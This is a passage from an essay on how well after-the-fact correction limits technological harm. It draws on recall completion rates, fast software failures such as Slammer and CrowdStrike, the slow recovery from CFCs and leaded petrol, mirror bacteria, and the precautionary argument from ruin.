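That looks slightly better than the record for cars, but it includes stock that never reached a customer. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop* (2017), the transcript of the meeting where staff presented the analysis, reports that manufacturers corrected around 90 per cent of the units they still held (in fiscal 2016), while the rate for units that consumers had was about 6 per cent. At those rates, if 700 of 1,000 faulty heaters were still in warehouses and shops and 300 were in homes, a recall would correct 648 heaters, or 65 per cent of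 the total, but leave 282 faulty ones in homes. The actual proportion of units already sold varied from case to case, but a high overall rate may mean only that the company had sold few of them.

Even the 65 per cent may be too high. Nancy Cowles of the advocacy group Kids In Danger pointed out at the meeting that recalls with a poor response tend to stay open, so they would be missing from a sample of closed cases. Carol Cave, the CPSC official presenting the data, agreed that this was possible.

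In 2024 Cowles's group, Kids In Danger, estimated that companies had corrected 22 per cent of the recalled units of children's products in consumers' hands. This is much better than 6 per cent, but the two figures cover different products and years, and the group depended on what companies let the CPSC release. Only 36 per cent of the reports it received on recalls from 2022 had enough information to analyse.

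Consumers respond better when the company contacts them directly. The consumer correction rate was about 50 per cent when a company could reach all or nearly all its customers by email, post or telephone, and 6 per cent when it relied on a press release. The rate also rose with price, from 4 per cent for products under $20 to about 32 per cent for those costing $10,000 or more. Two recalls of personal emergency transmitters, with roughly 200,000 units each, did exceptionally well. The companies knew who had the devices, and customers who might need one to call for help had a strong reason to reply.

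### When the owner throws the product away

A low correction rate doesn't always mean people are still in danger. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission*, a 2020 audit, gives the example of a toy from a fast-food meal. A parent who hears about the recall will probably throw the toy away, which removes the hazard, but the company has no way to count it.

Products that were gone before the recall also make the official rate understate the recall's effect. Suppose a company sold 1,000 toys and families had already thrown out 400. After the announcement, parents return 60 and throw out another 300. The official rate is 6 per cent, although the recall has removed 360 of the 600 remaining toys, or 60 per cent. Chuck Samuels, a lawyer at the 2017 meeting, told the CPSC that it had been using the wrong measure for decades and should estimate how many products people were still using.

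The bias is real, but nobody knows how large it is, and some errors inflate the count of corrected products instead. When a company posts a repair kit to a customer, the CPSC counts the product as corrected without knowing whether anyone fitted the kit. Deaths and injuries after a recall would be a better test. In three of the 865 cases, people died after the announcement. According to GAO, the agency looked into using deaths and injuries as a measure but gave up because the reports often didn't show whether the recalled defect was responsible. It planned to count visits to recall web pages instead, which measures awareness at best.

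Disposal also explains little of the 39 per cent shortfall in car recalls. NHTSA subtracts scrapped vehicles, and few owners discard a working car because of a recall letter, so most of the shortfall is cars that were not repaired.

### How delay puts products out of reach

A company has to know about a defect before it can recall a product, and some companies have kept that knowledge to themselves. Public Citizen's *U.S. Consumer Protection Officials Wait Months to Notify Public*, from around 2008, reported that companies took an average of 993 days to tell the CPSC about a known defect. The agency then took an average of another 209 days to tell the public, so customers learned of the defect more than three years after the company did. Public Citizen is an advocacy group, and it studied companies that the CPSC had fined for late reporting, so its averages are weak evidence about ordinary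 cases.

GAO examined a broader and more recent sample of 131 cases from 2016 to 2019. In 78 of them, CPSC staff took more than three months to reach even a preliminary finding that a product was hazardous. The agency can order a recall if a company refuses one, but it must hold a hearing first, and the company can go to court. Most such cases since 2010 took over a year, and one took almost seven years. The product can stay on sale in the meantime unless the agency gets a separate court order.

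During these delays more people buy the product, and each sale makes correction harder. A heater in the manufacturer's warehouse has about a 90% chance of being corrected. Once it is in a buyer's home, the chance is closer to 6%, or 50% if the company has the buyer's address. Cars also become less likely to be corrected as they age and change owners, but the decline is more gradual.

In the formula for lasting harm, u, the share of units that nobody reaches, did not depend on D, the correction delay. In real recalls u seems to grow with D, so acting early both limits the number of units in use and helps the supplier find a larger share of them. The CPSC's data fit this, since recalls that companies started promptly under a fast-track scheme had higher correction rates than those in which agency staff first had to establish the hazard. But the difference may not be due to speed alone, because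 companies that volunteer may be better at running recalls, and their products were often less dangerous.

### Repairs over the air

Some manufacturers can now repair a car by sending it new software wirelessly. NHTSA officials told GAO that these recalls have "very high completion rates" because the owner has to do very little. Such recalls were still a small share of all recalls but were becoming more common.

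NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025, which covers recalls that had reached their eighth quarterly report, suggests what "very high" might mean. Tesla, which often repairs its cars remotely, had five recalls of more than 29,000 vehicles each, with completion rates from 96.5 to 99.7 per cent. The largest involved 1,096,762 vehicles and reached 99.3 per cent. Tesla's seven smaller recalls reached 69 to 89 per cent. The list doesn't record repair methods, and BMW reached 99.1 per cent in a recall of about 15,800 vehicles, so a high rate alone doesn't prove that a repair was remote. Tesla's largest recall probably was, though, because it is hard to see how dealers could have got more than a million owners to make an appointment.

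Remote repair should also be faster, because nobody has to manufacture parts, book a mechanic or wait for a letter. Engineers still have to find the fault, then write and test the new software, so remote repair saves time mainly after the decision to act. It can't fix a fault like Takata's, which requires replacing a defective inflator. A bad wireless update can also reach every car at once.

### What makes a recall work

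For a recall to work, the supplier must be able to trace its products. The CPSC's figures show that recalls are more effective when companies can use a customer list to notify buyers directly, and recall completion rates fall for older cars as those lists go out of date.

A recall also requires a company that can pay for it. Ann Marie Buerkle, then acting chairman of the CPSC, told the 2017 meeting that nearly all the agency's recalls were voluntary and that it shouldn't expect companies to bankrupt themselves voluntarily. If a company can't act, the CPSC can still warn the public, but a warning doesn't provide a refund or a replacement part. Car owners were luckier with Takata, because the car manufacturers were solvent and could provide repairs even though the supplier was bankrupt.

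A remote switch lets a manufacturer carry out a recall with almost no involvement from the owner. Few household products have one, and whether an AI model does depends on how its developer released it.

Finally, a recall works only if the harm stops once the product is repaired or taken out of use. Repairing a faulty airbag removes the danger, and any airbag left unrepaired threatens only the people in that car. A recall that misses two vehicles in five can therefore still be worthwhile, because it prevents many injuries and the manufacturer can correct the design for later buyers, which is the kind of learning Wildavsky had in mind. Buerkle nevertheless thought it "far better" to keep a dangerous product off the market than to try to get it back, although that requires someone to recognise the danger before the product is sold.

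A completion rate that is excellent for cars may be far too low for other technologies. Tesla's 99.3 per cent completion rate left about 7,700 vehicles unrepaired, which is a very good result when each vehicle can hurt only a few people. The same recall would have failed if a single remaining unit could cause a catastrophe or copy itself.

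## Harms that spread faster than anyone can respond

Drug withdrawals and product recalls take months or years. Software can spread a harm worldwide in minutes. The doubling time in the delay formula can then be so short that the harm reaches everything it can affect before anyone acts.

### Slammer, 2003

Shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, a worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to another) called Slammer began infecting computers that ran Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a longer analysis by the same group, reports that the worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all.

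At Slammer's initial rate of spread, one infected machine would become 75,000 in a little over two minutes. The worm took longer because its own traffic clogged the networks. Network operators reacted quickly by ordinary standards, and many were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, since Slammer had already infected almost every machine it could. To limit it to 1 per cent of the machines it eventually infected, someone would have had to stop it about 80 seconds after it started.

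An earlier worm, Code Red, doubled every 37 minutes in 2001. An hour's delay would have let it roughly triple, so people had some chance of containing it early. Slammer could have doubled more than 400 times in an hour if there had been enough machines to infect.

A researcher had discovered the weakness in July 2002, and Microsoft had released a patch before the weakness became public. Six months later, tens of thousands of machines still lacked the patch, just as many recalled cars are never repaired.

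The worm stopped spreading because it ran out of machines to infect. It carried no destructive instructions, but the congestion it caused led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures, and disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. The congestion also alerted people to the worm, but fast harms are not always so obvious. Moore and colleagues thought that if the spread had lasted only ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack.

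### Knight Capital, 2012

The brokerage Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012, a technician failed to copy new software to one of the eight servers that sent its orders to market, which still held an obsolete program. On 1 August, a new type of order reactivated that program, which kept sending out orders that Knight had already filled. In 45 minutes, Knight made about 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

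A faster response would have helped here, because the faulty trades piled up over the whole 45 minutes and weren't doubling every few seconds. If the losses built up evenly, stopping after five minutes would have saved about $400 million. An internal system also began sending Knight staff emails that identified the error at 8:01 that morning, 97 in all, but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

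Once trading began, senior staff could see large positions building up in one account but couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. Technicians tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers developed the fault too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, the losses had nearly bankrupted it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

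### NotPetya, 2017

Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware on 27 June 2017 to cripple Ukrainian infrastructure. It caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, according to Auto Remarketing's *3 suggestions for handling cybercrime from 3 New York Fed economists*. Craig Williams of Cisco's security division Talos, quoted by InsideHook, called it the fastest-spreading malware his team had seen: "By the second you saw it, your data center was already gone." His account suggests that operators inside an infected company had almost no time to react, though it is an impression rather than a measured doubling time.

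One victim, the Danish shipping company Maersk, put its loss at $200 million to $300 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). Workers used WhatsApp and Post-it notes to keep cargo moving. To recover, Maersk reinstalled software on 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days, while employees handled about 80 per cent of the work volume manually, SecurityWeek reports.

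The harm also reached companies that the malware did not infect. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023), in *Pirates without borders*, found that disruption spread from the firms directly hit to their customers, which amplified the initial fall in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more.

### CrowdStrike, 2024

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its software for protecting companies' computers against attack. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). That is much faster than drugs or cars are usually recalled, but the update had already crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many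 belonged to organisations that run critical services.

CrowdStrike was sending the faulty update directly to all the machines, so the fault didn't need to copy itself from one to another. Withdrawing the update protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but not those that had already crashed. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* that repairing each affected computer required direct access to it. Remote updates make car recalls unusually effective, but here the update had disabled the machines that needed to receive the fix.

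By 24 July, more than 97 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The figure reached about 99 per cent on 29 July, which is within normal weekly variation. Stopping the source of the harm took 78 minutes, but restoring nearly all the machines took ten days.

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that the CrowdStrike outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and said it had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit*.

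Tully and colleagues detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Most of the disrupted services recovered within six hours, but about 8 per cent were down for more than two days. Of the 1,098 disrupted services examined, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. The researchers observed the hospitals' systems from outside, over the internet, so they could not tell whether any patient was harmed.

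### The harm's clock, the operator's clock and the institution's clock

It helps to measure separately how fast damage builds up in these failures, how long operators take to stop the source and make repairs, and how long courts, regulators and legislatures take to respond. The table leaves out NotPetya because there is only an impression of its speed.

| Case | Harm | Operators | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
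| Slammer | Over 90% of vulnerable machines in 10 minutes | Many networks blocked it within an hour | No prosecution by mid-2003 |
| Knight Capital | Over $460 million from 45 minutes of trading | 45 minutes to stop the orders | 14 months to a penalty |
| CrowdStrike | About 8.5 million machines in 78 minutes | 78 minutes to withdraw the update, 10 days to restore about 99% of machines | 10 months to a ruling that Delta could sue |

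Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has written extensively about this institutional lag, which he and others call the pacing problem. Technology changes continuously, while legislatures and agencies act slowly and at intervals, so rules are often outdated or missing when a harm appears. Formal assessments of new technologies and of environmental impacts were supposed to help by forecasting problems, but according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, they have rarely given governments the information they needed in advance. Many ended up addressing easier questions or became procedural requirements.

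Even a finished rule takes time to apply. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of sending orders to the market. Brokers had eight months, until July 2011, to comply, and the SEC extended the deadline for some requirements to the end of November, about a year after it adopted the rule.

The rule was nevertheless in force well before Knight's failure, so the pacing problem doesn't explain what went wrong. It required automatic controls to stop erroneous orders and orders that exceeded a firm's capital limits. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and wrongly concluded that they were good enough. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

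The court case over the CrowdStrike outage is even slower. Ten months after the outage, a Georgia judge decided only that Delta could try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Faster institutions could require better controls before the next failure, but they would be little help during one. If the SEC had worked ten times as fast, it would still have issued its order about six weeks after Knight's trading stopped.

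### What can replace a human response

Moore and colleagues concluded that system administrators could not respond to worms that spread as fast as Slammer, and that defences would have to detect and stop them automatically. A circuit breaker is a simple automatic defence that stops an activity when a measured quantity passes a limit. For example, American stock exchanges normally halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. They introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. In the delay model, a circuit breaker shortens the correction delay because nobody has to understand the fault before the activity stops.

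A circuit breaker works only if it monitors the right quantity and can stop the activity. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but none for the system that failed. The account where the unexplained trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. Another control capped the prices of orders, but it did not apply to the 212 orders involved because they had arrived before the market opened.

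Automatic shutdowns can also cause harm. A short pause does fairly little harm to a stock market. Operators could block Slammer's traffic without much disruption because it was easy to recognise and used a channel that was rarely essential. Moore and colleagues thought that if the worm had used a common internet service, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm itself.

In a staged rollout, the supplier sends an update to a small group, waits to see what happens, then moves on to larger groups. This slows the spread of any fault and gives people time to notice it. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1 per cent of the affected machines and waited, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

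CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. It didn't do this for the faulty update, which belonged to a class of updates meant to counter new attacks quickly. There was a sensible reason for the exception, since a staged release delays the latest protection for most customers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company introduced stages for these updates too after the outage. Customers now wait longer for protection against new attacks, but it is less likely to crash their machines.

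A staged rollout can miss a fault that doesn't appear while the rollout is under way. Knight installed its new software on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but the type of order that triggered the failure did not begin until 1 August. CrowdStrike had released four earlier updates of the same kind without trouble, which increased its confidence in the fifth, but none of the four had used the data field that contained the defect. A rollout over days or weeks would not reveal a harm like rofecoxib's, which took eighteen months to show against a placebo.

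Separating systems limits how much a harm can reach, however fast it spreads. NotPetya corrupted all but one of Maersk's domain controllers, the servers that verify users across a network, and the company had no backups of them. The remaining one was in a remote office in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline just before the attack, according to The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History*. Maersk was lucky, since nobody had planned this separation. Using different systems can have a similar effect, as when the CrowdStrike update left Mac and Linux computers unharmed. But separate and varied systems cost more to run, and people lose some of the convenience of having everything connected.

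All of these safeguards have to be in place before the harm begins, so they are ex ante measures even in a country whose official policy is to correct harms afterwards. They are still compatible with permissionless innovation, because a company can install a circuit breaker or release an update in stages without asking permission. They become ex ante regulation only when a government requires them.

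The practical disagreement is over whether companies will take enough of these precautions voluntarily. CrowdStrike's customers bore much of the cost of its mistake, so the company's own losses may have been too small to motivate enough precautions. But Knight stood to bear its own trading losses and still left its order system without an adequate control. The law already required one, which suggests that someone has to check safeguards as well as require them.

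### Learning from the first failure

Defenders of trial and error can reasonably reply that people learned to build many of these safeguards from failures they survived. Stock exchanges introduced trading halts after a crash, and CrowdStrike extended its staged rollouts after an outage. Nuclear and aviation engineers learn about severe accidents partly by studying smaller ones.

The safeguards also fit Wildavsky's theory better than most precautions do. He objected that anticipation requires people to know what will go wrong and how likely it is. CrowdStrike didn't need to foresee a mismatch in one data field to know that sending an update to fewer machines first would limit the damage. A staged rollout protects against many unknown faults, though people have to set it up in advance.

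Surviving a failure is useful only if those responsible learn a broad enough lesson. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. It fixed that system but didn't consider whether others could also send erroneous orders, and ten months later it lost about sixty times as much.

More fundamentally, correction after the fact requires a first failure small enough to survive. When a harm spreads faster than anyone can respond, its size depends on how much it can reach and how badly it damages each thing it reaches. The Slammer worm reached nearly every machine it could, but did little lasting damage to them. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers who analysed it, said in a San Diego Supercomputer Center announcement that a slightly larger version could have erased their hard drives. The internet's first worm this fast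 was survivable partly because its unknown author had not made it destructive.

A developer can often estimate how far a harm could spread by counting the connected machines before release, even if nobody can predict the fault. If a society could survive all those machines failing at once, it can wait to learn from the first accident. Otherwise, someone has to limit the reach before release, because afterwards may be too late.

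## Kinds and degrees of irreversible harm

Repair, the last of the five steps of correction, took about ten days after the CrowdStrike outage but was never possible for the people rofecoxib killed. Most harms fall between these two, and the risk of waiting for a harm to appear depends partly on how repairable it is.

In one sense every event is irreversible, so irreversibility in that sense can't help anyone choose between releasing a technology and holding it back. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of someone who plays tennis for an afternoon instead of working and can never get the afternoon back. Precautions are irreversible in the same way. If a government delays an Alaskan oil project by five years, nobody can have the oil at the time they would otherwise have had it.

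### Two meanings and a scale

Sunstein thinks people who worry about irreversible environmental damage have two things in mind. One is a loss that closes off later choices. Once a developer has built over a wild valley, nobody can choose to preserve it, even if they later learn it was worth preserving. People often pay to avoid losing choices this way. For example, an investor may buy land containing gold that costs too much to mine today, because the cost may fall. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value", and Sunstein thinks regulators should spend something extra on precautions that preserve it.

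The other meaning is a loss so distinctive that money or some other good can't really replace it, as when a species dies out. Sunstein argues that a payment, however large, is a different kind of thing from what was lost. He does not claim that such things are infinitely valuable, and people do put prices on the risk of losing them.

The two forms of repair are restoration and compensation. Restoration isn't possible when a loss closes off choices, and nothing can compensate for the loss of something distinctive. A death rules out both forms of repair. A company that scraps a factory too early may never be able to rebuild it, but money can make up for the loss.

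Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, calls a loss irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier situation, or if the available remedies are not enough. The second condition makes irreparability a matter of degree, so it is more useful to ask how long restoration would take and how much it would cost.

| Degree | What restoration takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repairable | Days to a few years, at a cost someone will pay | Computers that a faulty update crashed |
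| Slowly repairable | Decades, with continued effort | The ozone layer |
| Irreversible in practice | Centuries, or a cost nobody would pay | A contaminated aquifer |
| Absolutely irreversible | Nothing works | A death |

The same event can belong in different rows for different people. The ozone layer may recover this century, but its recovery will not reverse any deaths from skin cancer caused by the extra ultraviolet light. A harm can also move between rows as repair methods improve or as delay makes repair more expensive.

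### What blocks repair

Death is irreversible, and any compensation goes to someone other than the victim. But society can still learn from a death, and most safety rules exist because people died.

When a species goes extinct, its genetic information and its role among other species disappear. In 2003, scientists in Spain cloned a Pyrenean ibex from frozen cells, three years after the last one died. The kid lived for a few minutes, and even if it had been healthy, it would have been a female with no mate.

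Dilution is the main obstacle to removing persistent substances from the environment. A chemist can destroy CFC molecules in a laboratory, but nobody can collect them once they have mixed throughout the atmosphere. People can stop releasing CFCs and wait for natural processes to remove what is already there.

Organisms that reproduce are even harder to clean up, because stopping the source no longer stops the harm and the clean-up has to reach practically all of them. This occasionally succeeds, as when health workers eradicated smallpox by 1980, helped by a good vaccine, easily recognised symptoms, and the lack of an animal host. A released organism that crossbreeds with wild relatives has none of these advantages.

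Published knowledge spreads by copying, and its publisher can't recall copies that other people hold. In May 2013 the US State Department told a Texas group to take down its plans for a 3D-printed gun. People had already downloaded the plans about 100,000 times in two days, and copies stayed on file-sharing sites. Anyone can also copy the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model, so its developer can't recall them either. Knowledge that depends on practice is less permanent. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons takes skills that people pass on by working together, and that if nobody practised those skills for long enough, the weapons could be partly "uninvented".

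People could physically change institutions and infrastructure at any time, but everyone has arranged their affairs around the existing system and would have to change together. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in one night in September 1967, twelve years after 83 per cent of voters had rejected the idea. The switch would have cost more every year that Sweden put it off, because there would have been more cars and more junctions to rebuild, which illustrates the second half of Collingridge's dilemma.

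### CFCs, from 1974 to the 2060s

Chemists at General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants around 1930. CFCs seemed safe because, unlike older refrigerants, they didn't burn or poison people. They later proved dangerous because they were so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere broke them down.

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed in *Nature* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. The chlorine then attacks ozone, the gas that screens out most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation:

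Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. This was still a prediction, as nobody had yet measured any ozone loss from CFCs, although people had been using them for more than forty years.

The United States banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978. Little else happened until 1985, when British scientists described a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, thirteen years after scientists first hypothesized that CFCs deplete ozone and two years after the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. The protocol at first required governments only to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments required them to phase the chemicals out.

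The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) helps produce the official scientific assessment every four years. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 assessment projected that, if policies stay in place, ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The Antarctic recovery would therefore come about 79 years after the treaty.

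Recovery takes this long mainly because the chemicals decay slowly. If a substance has an average lifetime of L years, the share left t years after emissions stop is e^(−t/L). CFC-12, once a common refrigerant, lasts about 100 years on average, so 61 per cent of it would still be in the air fifty years after the last emission. Levels of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000, and WMO reports that they have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared.

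Even a successful repair is hard to see from one year to the next. The WMO (2026) bulletin ranks the 2025 ozone hole among the weakest since 1992. *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (The Pulse of NH, 2026, reprinted from ABC News) reports that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years because of unusual weather. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, said it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their peak. The same report puts the expected recovery in the 2070s, somewhat later than the 2022 assessment did.

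One cause of delay is that the treaty still lets manufacturers use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other chemicals. Governments allowed this because they assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that emissions from this use are holding back the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the emissions, together with space debris, could postpone it by up to a decade.

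Advocates of after-the-fact correction can fairly claim the ozone layer as a success. Newman and colleagues calculated in 2009 that without the Montreal Protocol, and with use of ozone-depleting chemicals growing by 3 per cent a year, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. But part of the success came from acting early, since governments signed the treaty while scientists were still arguing over what had caused the ozone hole. Research flights over Antarctica were already under way, but NASA announced the findings that largely settled the matter two weeks after the signing. Governments were also lucky that chlorine doesn't stay in the stratosphere for longer. If it had stayed for a thousand years, the same treaty would have come too late for anyone alive to benefit from the repair.

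### Leaded petrol, from 1922 to 2021

Thomas Midgley, who led the work on CFCs, had earlier found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. In this case, people warned about the product before it went on sale.

- 1922: Public health scientists warn the US government about lead in exhaust fumes.
- February 1923: The first filling station sells leaded petrol, in Dayton, Ohio.
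- October 1924: Five workers die of lead poisoning at a plant in New Jersey that makes the additive.
- May 1925: The manufacturer suspends sales, and the US Surgeon General calls a conference.
- January 1926: An expert committee finds no good grounds for a ban. Sales resume.
- 1970s: American regulators begin to reduce the lead in petrol.
- July 2021: Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stops.

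The correction took almost a century, even though people had foreseen the danger. In April 1925, a month before the conference, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public or the government noticed. The committee examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers in Ohio, and found no clear cases of poisoning from the petrol. Its members knew the exposure had been short. They cautioned that wider use might be more dangerous and asked for further research. The industry then paid for and controlled most of that research.

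Almost everybody had lead in their blood by the time better evidence arrived, which made the harm harder to detect. Doctors regarded the usual level as normal because they had no unexposed people for comparison. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that this level was perhaps a hundred times the natural one. CFCs were also in use worldwide, and affecting everyone, before anyone knew what to look for. A staged rollout would have helped little in either case unless it had lasted for decades.

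McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or an average of about 2.6 points per person. They extrapolated from studies of some children to the whole population, and some of the lead came from paint and pipes. The true total could be much lower and still be very large.

Doctors can remove some lead from a child's blood, but that doesn't seem to undo the damage. In a trial of 780 children, published in 2001, the treatment lowered their lead levels but made no difference to their test scores. Removing lead from petrol worked much better for children born later. The average blood lead level in young American children fell from about 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to less than 1. The population recovered even though the harm to the exposed children was permanent, and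 which of these matters more is a moral question.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which some of them had been working towards creating. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same ones, such as left-handed amino acids in its proteins. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. No such organism exists, and the scientists thought that building one was at least a decade away.

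They were worried because immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants without provoking an adequate defence. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. If it could find enough food whose molecules have no handedness, it might spread through many ecosystems at once, and nobody could then remove it. They recommended that no one create such an organism unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

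Nobody can be sure that a mirror bacterium would thrive outside a laboratory, and some biologists thought the warning premature. An experiment to find out could itself cause the accident. But holding back would sacrifice unusually little. No company sells mirror bacteria, no patient depends on them, and most of the expected benefits seem to be available from the mirror molecules alone. As Collingridge argued, a technology is easiest to control at this early stage, and here people have at least a plausible idea of what to control. The case half meets Wildavsky's two conditions for anticipation, that people can predict a change well and know what to do about it, because the remedy is simple but the prediction is uncertain.

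### Irreversible is not the same as catastrophic

A harm can be irreversible or catastrophic without being both. A catastrophic harm is so large that those responsible could not compensate for it and the affected society might not recover.

| | Society can absorb it | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A computer outage lasting a few days | A continent without electricity for months, with a grid that engineers could rebuild |
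| Irreversible | A death in a car crash | Human extinction |

Engineers could rebuild the grid after the blackout, but many people might die before they finished, and that harm could not be reversed. Large harms are rarely reversible in every respect, which is one reason people conflate catastrophic harm with irreversible harm.

Leaded petrol meets only half of the definition of a catastrophe. Its manufacturers could never have paid for the damage, but the societies that used it carried on and grew richer, and few people noticed a loss of two or three IQ points. A harm can be permanent and enormous in total without ever feeling like an emergency, because it is spread across so many people.

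Trial and error can work for the car crash, and perhaps for the blackout if the society has the reserves Wildavsky wanted, but it can't work for extinction, the exception Crawford made.

### The argument from ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) turn this last point into a general rule. They borrow the idea of ruin from gambling and insurance. A gambler can win back a partial loss but can't keep playing after losing everything. Ruin is an "absorbing barrier", a state that can't be reversed, and they apply the idea of ruin to society when a harm is both global and impossible to recover from.

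If n gambles are independent and each carries a chance p of ruin, the chance that at least one causes ruin is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Number of gambles | Chance of ruin at 1% each | Chance of ruin at 1 in 10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | Practically 100% | 63% |

A 1 per cent risk of destroying society might look acceptable for a sufficiently valuable technology. A society that accepts that risk a hundred times has about a 63 per cent chance of destroying itself, even though the hundredth decision looks as reasonable as the first. A record of survival is not very reassuring, because any society that can examine its record must have survived so far.

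Taleb and colleagues measure a harm by adding up the destruction over the time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so they treat the harm as infinite and argue that any chance of it, however small, outweighs every finite benefit. They conclude that cost-benefit analysis does not apply, and that people who propose an action with a suspected risk of ruin should have to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

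The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the risk stays the same each time. If people learn enough to halve the risk after every gamble, starting from 1 per cent, the cumulative risk stays below 2 per cent however long they continue. Wildavsky would expect such learning, but it depends on near misses that reveal the danger, and some risks may give no warning.

Treating the loss of humanity's future as infinite is harder to defend. Humanity will not last forever whatever it does, so the loss would be immense but finite. An infinite loss would also rule out almost any action, because almost any action has some conceivable chance of contributing to the end of the world. Refusing to act carries such a chance too, since a forbidden technology might have stopped a pandemic. Both options then have infinite expected harm, so the rule can't recommend either.

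Taleb and colleagues anticipate part of this objection by limiting the principle to harm that could spread through an entire system, so it doesn't forbid crossing the road or scratching one's nose. They would not use it against vaccines, or against nuclear power on a modest scale, where an accident stays local. They also warn that people often mistake local harm for ruin and then do more damage by overreacting.

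The argument then depends on identifying which risks could be ruinous, and Taleb and colleagues' main example shows how hard this is. They place genetically modified crops firmly in the forbidden class because the plants can crossbreed with wild ones and most people eat them. That shows how a harm might spread, but they don't explain how it would become large enough to ruin a civilisation. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no substantiated evidence that these foods were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Taleb and colleagues would answer that absence of evidence proves little about rare disasters. That is a fair point, but the same answer could be used to defend a mistaken claim that a technology is ruinous.

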